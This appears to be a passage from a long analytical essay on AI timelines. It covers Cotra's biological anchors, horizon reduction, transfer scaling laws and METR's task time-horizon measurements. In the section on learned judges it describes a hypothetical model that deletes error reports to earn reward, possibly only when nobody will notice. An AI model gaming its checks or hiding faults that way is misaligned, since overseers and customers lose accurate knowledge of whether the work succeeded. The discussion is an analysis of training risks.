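Comparing AI systems with animals can narrow this range a little. Cotra notes that training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took about 10^23 FLOP, as much as the world's nervous systems perform in less than a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. AI systems had also made substantial progress in recognising objects and controlling movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favoured.

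The energy needed for computation limits how much the AI systems of 2026 could have used. Current AI chips save energy by using less precise arithmetic, and need only about 10^-12 joules per FLOP. At that rate, 10^41 FLOP would take about 10^29 joules, roughly a billion years of the world's electricity production. One year of that production would power only about 10^32 FLOP. Engineers therefore achieved whatever these systems can do with at least nine orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra attributes to evolution.

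Some of that saving comes from copying. Language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so their success doesn't show that engineers could produce intelligence from nothing with as little compute. This hardly affects the upper limit, because engineers don't have to start from nothing. It does matter for abilities that models can't learn from human text, since engineers might have to search for these without examples to copy.

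Shulman and Bostrom suggest studying which environments are best for evolving intelligence, how much computation they take, and how easily other methods can reproduce what evolution designed. For example, researchers could train the same simple ability with an evolutionary method and with gradient descent, then compare how much computation each needs as the task gets harder. If the gap kept growing, they would have better reason to expect that engineers could reach human-level abilities with far less computation than evolution used. A constant gap would suggest a smaller reduction.

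### Does one process's cost tell us anything about another's?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander, quotes the exchange that followed at length. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can use 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is silly because we know how brains and computer chips use energy. We know much less about how they use computation, so comparing their computation seems more reasonable, but Yudkowsky thought it was just as unfounded. Similarly, natural selection and a team of researchers design minds so differently that the computation one uses needn't resemble what the other uses.

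He supported this with an earlier forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2008 computers reached the level Moravec had specified, but human-level AI didn't follow.

Karnofsky replied that he would take an analysis based on power consumption seriously if it met certain conditions. AI systems would have to improve steadily as they used more power. They would have to show insect-like abilities when they used about as much as an insect, and begin to recognise images and speech as they approached the level of a human brain. No better measure could be available. He thought computation met these conditions reasonably well, and he regarded the estimates as an aid to thinking about timelines, not as his own forecast.

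This is a good defence of comparing the size of an AI model with the size of a brain, but a weaker defence of the evolution anchor. The equivalent evidence would be AI training that reached each animal's level of ability with about as much compute as evolution had used to get there, and AlphaStar had already reached its level with far less. Yudkowsky therefore has a strong case against using 10^41 FLOP to predict how much compute training will actually take.

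An upper limit requires a weaker connection between the two processes. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in a discussion that Alexander quotes. If researchers quickly find the best method for whatever amount of computation they have, they will match evolution at the latest when they have as much computation as it used, and sooner if evolution used a worse method.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that engineers will find good methods quickly. Yudkowsky argued that extra computation often can't make up for an outdated method. He doubted, for example, that anyone could build a professional-level Go program with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the computation of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Mark Xu, replying to a similar objection from Kosoy, suggested that each method benefits from more computation only up to a point, after which it improves very slowly. If so, 10^41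 FLOP could be far more than today's methods can use. Engineers would then have to find a better method or rerun evolution itself, which would bring back the uncertainty about environments and luck.

Yudkowsky expected engineers to need far less computation than evolution used. He reluctantly estimated that the requirement lay somewhere between the computation used by evolution and that used in a human childhood. He expected new methods to move AI training towards the childhood end, because a child's learning draws far more information from each experience than natural selection does.

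### How likely is a cost above the limit?

Cotra put about 10% probability on transformative AI needing more training computation than her evolution hypothesis implies, given the methods of 2020. She thought 25% would also be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50%.

Cotra kept the figure low because of the progress AI had already made with so little computation, the ways engineers could improve on natural selection, and the size of the compute budget. A run of 10^41 FLOP would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020. It could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of the time, with more data than existing trends suggested it would need. Cotra doubted that even experts could say with confidence that such a run would fail, since hardly any of them had considered one. Their unfamiliarity is a fair reason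 not to be confident of failure, but it is little evidence that the run would succeed.

She kept some probability above the limit because training might fail in ways that more computation wouldn't fix. For example, gradient descent might always get stuck on mediocre models, even if one of the possible models was transformative. The human brain might also be much more powerful than she had estimated, or models might need far more experience per parameter than existing ones did.

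Cotra's total probability above 10^41 FLOP is at least 15%. On top of the 10%, Cotra gave another 10% to the evolution hypothesis and centred it on 10^41 FLOP, so about half of that hypothesis's probability also lies above that figure.

She centred the hypothesis on her estimate of evolution's computation even though she believed that engineers could do better than evolution. She said that her count might be too low, because it left out the precursors of neurons and the chemistry of early animals, and she wanted to give some weight to machine learning researchers who would expect engineers to need even more computation. Lowering the figure by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below her estimate for long-horizon training, which already assumed that gradient descent works better than natural selection. She called her decision "an easy fudge" and said that she had spent less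 time on this hypothesis than on any other.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, gave the evolution hypothesis much less weight in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, assigning it 3% in his best guess and 5% in what he called his independent impression. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute the low weight to the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms. That inefficiency is a good reason to doubt that training will take as much computation as evolution did, but evolution's computation could still be an upper limit. Hobbhahn's weights for Cotra's six hypotheses add up to 90%, so, like her, he left 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.

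## Could training on short tasks be enough?

Engineers would need far less computation than evolution used if they rarely had to wait months or years for feedback. Cotra listed several ways to avoid the wait, all forms of horizon reduction, which turns a task with late feedback into training problems with early feedback.

### Ways to get feedback sooner

The simplest method is to imitate people who already do the task well. Engineers collect records of experts at work, and the model learns to predict what the expert does next. It gets feedback on each prediction immediately, even if the expert's decision took years to produce a benefit.

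Cotra gave the example of a customer service agent. Engineers would first train a model on general text to write sensible English. They would then train it further, or fine-tune it, on transcripts of customer service calls to predict the representatives' replies. The horizon is at most the length of a call, usually a few minutes. Cotra expected it to be much shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is English, where mistakes show up within a word or so. The right reply also often depends only on what the customer just said.

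Imitation can fail when the model gets into situations that the experts avoided. If it misunderstands a request, it may face a customer who is angrier than any in the transcripts, and it has no example of how to recover. A longer task gives it more chances to make such a mistake and more time for the effects to build up.

The model can improve on its transcripts if people rate its calls. Engineers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate any call. They then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. People have to rate only a sample of calls, because the reward model can score millions more. Cotra pointed out that this works especially well if recognising a good answer is much easier to learn than producing one, because a small reward model trained on little human feedback is then enough.

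A reward model can also score the steps of a long task. An experienced manager can often tell that a product launch is badly planned before anyone has bought the product, and a reward model could learn to predict the manager's opinion. This fails if the manager is wrong about which plans work, or if the model being trained finds plans that only look good. Even a simple scoring rule can help. Kim and colleagues, for example, stabilised training by rewarding a model for finishing part of a puzzle.

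Another method is to build long decisions out of short reasoning steps. In Cotra's example, someone sells a company because they think it is worth less than the offer. They think this because the company would need many more users to justify the price, and they have no good ideas for finding them. A model could learn each step from quick feedback, and software could chain the steps. Engineers could then train the model to give the final answer directly, so that it starts the next chain with better first guesses. Repeating this cycle is called expert iteration.

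DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go this way. Given a position, its network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses the network to explore many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then makes the network imitate the search and brings its estimates closer to the games' actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

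Search works well in chess because the rules specify exactly what each move leads to and who has won. A model deciding whether to sell a company can only estimate the consequences. If the estimate is wrong, reasoning for longer may only take the model further from the truth, and training on the result then reinforces the mistake. Zeng and colleagues partly solved this problem for the ARC-AGI-3 games by having models write the rules as programs, but a company has no short list of rules for a model to discover.

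Training on short tasks may also teach a model to do longer ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model, trained on arithmetic with more and more digits, would eventually handle numbers of any length. The most natural way to do well on all the practice problems is to learn the rules of arithmetic, which don't change when the numbers get longer.

*h1* (2025) describes a similar experiment with language models. The experimenters linked maths problems at the level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old into chains, in which later problems depended on the answers to earlier ones, so short problems could supply tasks of any length. The models trained on short chains and then on longer ones, with a reward only for the final answer. Their accuracy on harder tests, including competition problems, increased by a factor of up to 2.06. They outperformed the comparison models even when every model could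 make many attempts at each problem, which suggests that they had learned new ways to reason and hadn't just become more consistent.

Starting with short chains helps because the model succeeds often enough to learn. If it solves each problem half the time, it will complete a chain of ten in only about one of 1,024 attempts. But if it first practises chains of nine until it nearly always gets them right, it will complete a chain of ten about half the time or more. *h1* includes a mathematical argument that this kind of practice exponentially reduces the number of attempts needed, compared with starting at full length.

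This approach stops working when longer tasks require something that short ones never include, such as the unfamiliar puzzle techniques that Kim and colleagues' models struggled with. Running a company for ten years probably means going through a recession, which a week-long business exercise hardly ever includes. A model can at least read about a century of recessions, and that covers more of them than any executive has experienced.

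Finally, companies can choose work that gives quick feedback. In 2020, Cotra thought short-horizon models could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the valuable work people did. Her examples included customer service, scheduling, routine programming and factory tasks such as tying knots. Law, consulting and medicine also include many separate cases that take hours or days.

Even research may have a shorter horizon than it seems. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, made this point in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. If a scientist needs a year of work to produce the equivalent of one data point, that is about 2,000 hours at 40 hours a week. This comes to seven million seconds, less than a quarter of a calendar year. Shah considered even this a very conservative overestimate. Training with a horizon of that length would still take a lot of compute,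 5 × 10^37 FLOP using the central values in Cotra's formula.

If AI does only short tasks, people have to do the longer ones, and the economy can't grow much faster than people can do them. Cotra thought people might make up for the models' weaknesses while the models still did enough to count as transformative.

She expected engineers to combine these methods. For work that takes hours or days, they could train models mostly on five-minute pieces, then add a few longer examples and use human feedback for whatever was still too hard. Setting this up would take time and expertise, so she thought engineers were more likely to get the horizon down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

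### How short and long horizons average out

Even with horizon reduction, a model may be able to learn some skills only from late feedback. The compute needed for training then depends on how many examples the model needs to learn those skills. Cotra's example is an agent that must control a complicated body, as in QWOP, a computer game in which players move a runner's thighs and calves separately. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it moves left for 10,000 time steps, and nothing otherwise.

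Learning how to move is very difficult, but each attempt shows quickly whether it worked. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but the answer is only "keep going left". If the agent needs N data points to learn how to move and M data points to learn which way to go, the average horizon is:

(N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

The average is two steps if there are a million data points about moving and 100 about direction, but about 5,000 if there are equal numbers of each.

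Cotra thought OpenAI's Dota program might be a real example of this. A typical game takes about 20 minutes, but she put the program's horizon at about two minutes in the draft and gave a higher figure in a later interview. The program's excellent combat skills made up for its mediocre strategy, so it may have needed relatively few long examples.

The example of the moving agent assumes that engineers have already solved part of the problem. As Cotra describes the task, the agent gets no reward until it has moved left for 10,000 steps, so it would get no earlier signal that its movement was improving. Engineers would have to add an early reward, such as one for any distance it covers. That reward is easy to choose for walking, but much harder to choose for managing a company.

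People who discussed the draft with Cotra disagreed about what mix of short- and long-horizon training a transformative model would need. Some expected that nearly all the training could be next-word prediction and similar tasks, which would give the model useful concepts it could apply to most skills after very little fine-tuning. Others expected that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data would have to cover long-horizon skills, especially learning over months or years, and that this data would account for nearly all the training compute. Cotra initially leaned towards the second view but ended up very uncertain.

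Her version with steadily rarer long data points is a compromise between these views, in which short skills partly carry over to longer ones. Each timescale gets a fraction q of the data that the shorter ones have left over, and the tenth and longest, 10^9 seconds or about 32 years, gets everything that remains. The average horizon in seconds is:

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10^2(1 − q)^2 + … + 10^8(1 − q)^8] + 10^9(1 − q)^9

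If q is 0.8, then 10(1 − q) is 2, and the sum is easy to work out:

H = 0.8 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256) + 512 = 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes

If q is 0.2, then 10(1 − q) is 8:

H = 0.2 × (1 + 8 + 64 + … + 8^8) + 8^9 = 138 million seconds, or about 4.4 years

The table adds other values of q and uses the central values in Cotra's formula to calculate the training compute.

| q | Share of data with a 32-year horizon | Average horizon | Training compute |
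|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 in a trillion | 1.9 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9.1 seconds | 6 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 6 × 10^33 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 25 days | 10^37 FLOP |
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 4.4 years | 9 × 10^38 FLOP |

Each timescale is ten times as long as the one before but gets only 1 − q times as much data. If q is above 0.9, each timescale therefore uses less total computation than the one before, and the longer ones hardly affect the average. Below 0.9, total computation grows with each timescale. At q = 0.8, only one data point in two million has a 32-year horizon, yet those data points use more than half of the computation.

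The result also depends heavily on the longest timescale. If that timescale were four months instead of 32 years, the average horizon would fall to four minutes for q = 0.8 and to 25 days for q = 0.2. The formula assumes that q is the same at every timescale, which nobody has shown.

### Does the genome limit what a model must learn slowly?

Cotra suggested that the size of the genome, 750 megabytes, could cap the number of long data points a transformative model needs. The model could still have 3 × 10^14 parameters, but it would need only as many long data points as a model with 750 million parameters would.

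Cotra's formula gives about 2 × 10^10 long data points, or one in 30,000 of the total. If these lasted a year each and all the others lasted a second, the average horizon would be 17 minutes. For this estimate, she assumed that long data points last about five years on average, which would raise the average horizon to an hour and a half. A model could therefore need billions of examples that each last years and still have an average horizon far shorter than a human generation.

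The limit could be too high, since much of the genome has little to do with learning. It could also be too low, because the genome's size doesn't measure how many attempts evolution needed to find it. A safe's combination may have only six digits, but a thief guessing at random will need hundreds of thousands of attempts. Cotra's calculation assumes that long data points are about as informative as the data that existing networks learn from. Shah doubted that the same scaling law would hold for a model as compact as a genome and treated the genome's size as fairly weak evidence for shorter horizons.

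Another commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* thought Cotra should have compared the genome with the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much to change a network's parameters at each step. The commenter compared the parameters with a person's synapses, which hold far more information than their genes because people learn a great deal during their lives. On this view, a whole human life corresponds to one training run, and engineers might need only 10 to 100 runs to find good settings.

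Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, so 100 lifetimes would take about 10^26 FLOP, far less than her genome-based estimate. The lower figure assumes that engineers can choose good settings after very few attempts, as they do for large language models by testing small ones first. Evolution had to try vastly more genomes. The commenter also thought that brains and current AI models use different kinds of algorithms, which makes any such comparison less reliable.

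### How much late feedback can pre-training replace?

Pre-training means training a model on general text before fine-tuning it. If pre-training teaches most of what a long task requires, the model may need only a few long examples during fine-tuning.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect for language models learning the programming language Python. It compared models that started with random parameters to models pre-trained to predict English text. For each pre-trained model, it calculated the "effective data transferred", which is how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pre-training. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on 300,000 characters of Python, and the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that amount.

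When Python was scarce, the results closely fitted this equation:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters), and N is the number of parameters. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, while using ten times as much Python multiplies it by only about 1.5. Pre-training is therefore most valuable for large models with little fine-tuning data. It made small models worse when they had plenty of Python.

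Shah used the equation to estimate how much pre-training could reduce the cost of a long task, in a later comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. He assumed that the task's horizon is ten million times longer than that of pre-training. If a model needs M FLOP to learn from short data points, it would then need 10^7 × M to learn the long task without pre-training. He also assumed that either kind of training takes 10^13 data points, which is about a sixty-fifth of the number that the central values in Cotra's formula give. The calculation has four steps:

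1. Make the model c times larger than Cotra's estimate of 3 × 10^14 parameters. A larger model also needs more data, so pre-training costs c^1.8 × M.
2. Set D_T to 10^13, so that pre-training replaces nearly all the long data. Solving the equation for D_F shows that the model still needs 7.7 × 10^17 × c^-2.1 long data points.
3. Add the cost of pre-training to the cost of the remaining long data, which gives M × (c^1.8 + 7.7 × 10^11 × c^-2.1).
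4. Find the value of c that makes the total as small as possible. It is about 1,160, and the total is 6 × 10^5 × M.

Pre-training a much larger model would therefore reduce the training needed to learn the long task by a factor of about 16. Shah had already guessed that the reduction would be a couple of orders of magnitude, so this didn't change his forecast much.

But the third step leaves out some of the compute. A model that is c times larger also needs c times as much compute for each long data point, so the second term should be c times higher. The lowest total is then about 4 × 10^7 × M, more than four times the compute needed to train the original model without pre-training. Keeping the model at its original size would take less compute, but pre-training would then replace only about 13% of the long data.

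The result is very different if pre-training resembles the final task more closely. Hernandez and colleagues also pre-trained models on an equal mix of English text and other programming languages. This raised the constant in the equation from 19,000 to 210,000 and lowered the exponent of D_F from 0.18 to 0.096. With these values, and counting the missing compute, pre-training cuts the compute needed for the long task by a factor of about 2.5 and the number of long data points from ten trillion to about 400 million.

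Neither result is a good forecast. Shah called his own calculation "super bogus" because there is no reason to expect the same numbers for transformative tasks, and the equation may not hold for such large models. Hernandez and colleagues tested the equation only on predicting Python code, so they didn't know whether it would hold for reinforcement learning. The constant of 19,000 also depends on measuring data in characters. It would have been about 2,900 if they had used blocks of ten characters, and nobody knows how many characters of data are equivalent to a year of running a company.

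Later work suggests that there may also be a limit to what pre-training can replace. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different equation, in which the error on the new task includes this term:

(A × p^-α + G) × f^-β

p is the amount of pre-training, f is the amount of fine-tuning, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. More pre-training shrinks the first part of the bracket towards zero but doesn't affect G, the "transfer gap". If G is large, the model still needs a lot of fine-tuning, regardless of how much pre-training it has had. For a long task such as running a company, G would represent what a model can't learn from books, emails and short exercises. The paper notes that another equation might fit the data better.

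Researchers could test this on a small scale by pre-training models on short versions of a task, fine-tuning them on longer versions, and measuring how the number of long examples needed changes with length. If that number fell at least as fast as the length increased, longer tasks would take no more compute to learn.

### From knowledge to long-term goals

Shah's calculation treats a long task as a new skill, but the model may already have learned much of what the task requires. To predict the next word in a company's history, a model has to learn what tends to happen after a rushed expansion or a price war. After training on many such histories, it can predict reasonably well which actions lead to which results in the long run. A little fine-tuning might then be enough to make it choose actions for their long-term effects.

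Much of long-term planning consists of short tasks, such as listing options and considering what could go wrong. A model that could do each of these well and kept good notes might manage a ten-year project without having been trained on one.

This argument better supports the claim that models could pursue long-term goals than the claim that they would be good at achieving them. Like the left-moving agent's choice of direction, simple long-term behaviour such as saving money for later may take very few examples to learn. But models trained mainly on early feedback should still be worse at complicated skills that only late results can test. Forming new concepts and developing a deep understanding of a field may be such skills, because they can take months and progress is hard to judge along the way.

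Models may not need to be very good at long-horizon skills to compete with people, who also get few chances to practise them. The future is also harder to predict further ahead. Extra skill makes a big difference to a weather forecast for tomorrow, but almost none to a forecast for a particular day next year. If business strategy is similar, a model without long-horizon training may not be at much of a disadvantage. This argument is weaker for scientific research, since a deep understanding of a field can stay useful for decades.

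### Where early feedback may run out

A model that perfectly imitates experts also imitates their mistakes. Such a model could still transform the economy, because companies can run many copies of it at high speed. But research depends on ideas nobody has written down yet, so a model that only predicts what researchers would do may not surpass the people it learned from.

Expert iteration offers a way past this limit, as AlphaZero showed by becoming better at chess than any person without studying human games. Language models have also gone beyond their examples in mathematics. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presents a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the power of quantum computers, as a preview of research by mostly automated systems. A model can attempt many proofs and get quick feedback on which ones work. Companies can't test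 ten-year business strategies that way, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that models could go beyond their examples in business.

Learned judges create a different problem, because training rewards whatever the judge scores highly. Suppose an AI model writes software for a company. The company could ask experts to read the code and the model's explanation, but they may miss faults that would be obvious once customers used the program. Running the program for an hour and rewarding the model if there are no error reports would be a better test of whether the software works, but it would also reward code that deletes the error reports.

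The company may discover the missing reports months later and add the case to the training data as an example of what not to do. This feedback arrives months after the action, so the training horizon has grown again. The model may learn to leave the reports alone, or to delete them only when nobody will find out. Early feedback therefore works best on tasks where people can reliably recognise good work early, and these tasks need late feedback least.

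Some skills also leave hardly any record to imitate. A surgeon's notes don't describe how hard to pull on a thread, and a potter may be unable to explain when the clay feels right. Companies have started to record these skills. Clark describes Tactus, a cloth glove from Meta's research laboratory that records a person's sense of touch and hand movements in fine detail as they handle objects. Robots could learn from the recordings much as language models learn from text. But someone has to wear the glove for every hour of data, whereas enormous quantities of text already existed when language models were first trained.

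Learning over months, the skill that Cotra was most concerned about, may be particularly hard to record. Scientific papers mostly report what researchers concluded and leave out how their judgment improved over the preceding years. In-context learning suggests that training on ordinary text can give models some ability to learn. Companies could add to this training data by saving new employees' emails, drafts and notes from their first day, and training models to predict what each person would do next. The records might show that an employee handled a problem badly in March and well in September, but the model would have to infer what the employee had learned in between.

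## Have longer tasks slowed AI progress?

When a company moves reinforcement learning from maths problems to programs that would take an engineer several days to write, each attempt uses more computation before it gets a score, so the same amount of computation produces fewer scores. Progress should therefore slow as training tasks get longer, unless something makes up for the extra computation.

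In spring 2026, Patel asked in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* why longer tasks hadn't slowed AI progress. This was the first of four questions, and he offered $20,000 in prizes for essays of up to 1,000 words on any of them. Between GPT-4 and o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, the computation used for reinforcement learning had grown by many orders of magnitude. Patel wrote that people had also expected a slowdown because companies couldn't immediately repeat that growth, yet progress had stayed fast and might even have sped up. He received more than 600 essays, but all three winners answered other questions.

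Companies publish little about what they spend on reinforcement learning, so most of the evidence comes from what the finished models can do.

### How METR measures task length

The most widely quoted evidence is METR's task time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took during quality testing.

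The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks.

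METR counts a task as long only if it doesn't divide easily into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals another bug.

### What METR found

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It then increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and published revised estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. The table compares the doubling times before and after the revision.

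| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Yearly growth at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row changed little partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In both versions, horizons grew faster after 2024 than before, whereas under the cost argument growth should have slowed.

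The size of the acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. On the revised tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. But models measured on the same tasks also improved quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling about every three and a half to four months.

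By May 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks, including some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is slower than the 89-day doubling time in the January revision, but the tasks and models had changed, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown.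 Horizons were still growing about twice as fast as the long-run rate, which is one doubling every seven months.

### How reliable is the trend?

The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. The January revision included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. If the experts overestimated how long the other 26 take, the newest models would seem better than they are, and progress would seem to speed up when it hadn't.

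One of the measure's main authors acknowledged this problem in a list of the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) and said that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A later analysis by METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

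The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time stays the same if all horizons are wrong by the same factor.

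ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, its time estimates for the long tasks would be too short for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than METR reported.

The trend also covers a narrow part of human work. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, according to the list of limitations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require working with others. The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who already knows a company's software might finish much sooner.

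AI companies have begun to publish data on their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend, using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Its figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the same models' benchmark scores had suggested horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

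This is some of the best evidence that progress on real work is slower than METR's chart suggests, but the gap may be partly artificial. The longer horizons were converted from an index of many benchmarks, which may be a poor guide to METR's measure. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no model could complete 80% of them.

### Task length and feedback delay

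Even a perfect version of METR's chart would only indirectly test the argument that late feedback increases the compute needed for training, because long tasks don't necessarily involve late feedback in training.

METR notes that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, partly because the agents take fewer steps. An agent can often write a program in one attempt, where a person would look things up and try several versions. A task that takes a person two hours may therefore involve much less than two hours of work for the model.

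The model may also never have trained on tasks that long. It could have trained on one-hour tasks and then completed a ten-hour task in METR's test, just as the models in *h1* applied what they had learned on short chains of maths problems to harder tests. In that case, horizons could keep doubling without delaying the rewards in training. METR's results would look the same if the company had instead trained the model on ten-hour tasks, but continued progress would then mean that the company had found a way to pay for the extra computation.

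### How little a late reward reveals

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out how inefficient reinforcement learning is. If the only feedback is whether an attempt passed or failed, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt gains at most one bit of information from all of them. In pre-training, it would get feedback on every token.

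Training on longer tasks provides less information per token. In one of METR's sets of tasks, o3 could use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read. Ord estimates that training on such long tasks would provide less than one bit of information per million tokens generated. Each bit would take at least 100 times as many tokens as it would with 10,000-token attempts.

A result is also less informative if the model nearly always fails. If the chance of success is p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is:

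−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides one bit of information on average when the chance of success is 50%, but only about 0.08 bits when it is 1%. Harder tasks can therefore provide less information per attempt, while also requiring more compute. Patel made the same general argument when he described falling reward signal per FLOP, though he limited it to simple training methods that learn only from the final result.

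Ord also used charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much reinforcement-learning computation it takes to raise a model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. At the rate in the chart for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much computation. A later chart that included o3 showed a similar rate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as computation grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

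These figures show that reinforcement learning can be very expensive, but not that longer tasks make it more expensive. The competition's problems didn't get longer as the models improved, although the models' reasoning might have. A company that had to pay ten times as much for each additional 15 points would quickly run out of money, however long the tasks were.

Counting bits also ignores how useful each bit is. A model may get thousands of bits of feedback about which synonym an author chose, and only one about whether its program works. That one bit may do more to improve its programming, especially if pre-training has already taught it to write programs and it only needs to learn which of its approaches work. Ord's argument is more worrying for skills that pre-training doesn't teach, because the model then has to learn a lot from rare and late rewards.

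### Small improvements can make much longer tasks possible

Part of the answer to Patel's question may be that long tasks magnify small improvements. Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is:

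s = p^n

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

n = ln s / ln p

At a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps, since ln 0.5 is −0.693 and ln 0.99 is −0.01005. A model that gets 99.9% right can complete a task of about 693 steps, which is ten times longer, even though its accuracy per step is less than one percentage point higher.

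When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete. For that length to double every 3.6 months, models would have to make about 90% fewer mistakes per step each year. This improvement could look like a slowdown on a test of single steps, because a score of 99% can rise by only one more point.

The formula also suggests that models could get better at long tasks without late rewards, if practice on short tasks makes each step more reliable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) partly fits this. It found that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. But the same difficulty could mean that agents lack a separate skill, such as keeping track of a plan.

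METR's results for GPT-5 show that independent mistakes can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, each attempt should have had roughly a 50% chance of success. The chance of getting the same result in all six attempts at a task would then be about 3%. But GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. On most of these tasks, success seems to have depended on whether GPT-5 could do something the task required rather than on chance mistakes.

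Sinha and colleagues found another departure from the formula. Models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the text they were working from. This effect was much weaker in models that reasoned before each answer. A model that learns to recover from mistakes can therefore complete longer tasks, even if it makes its first mistake just as early.

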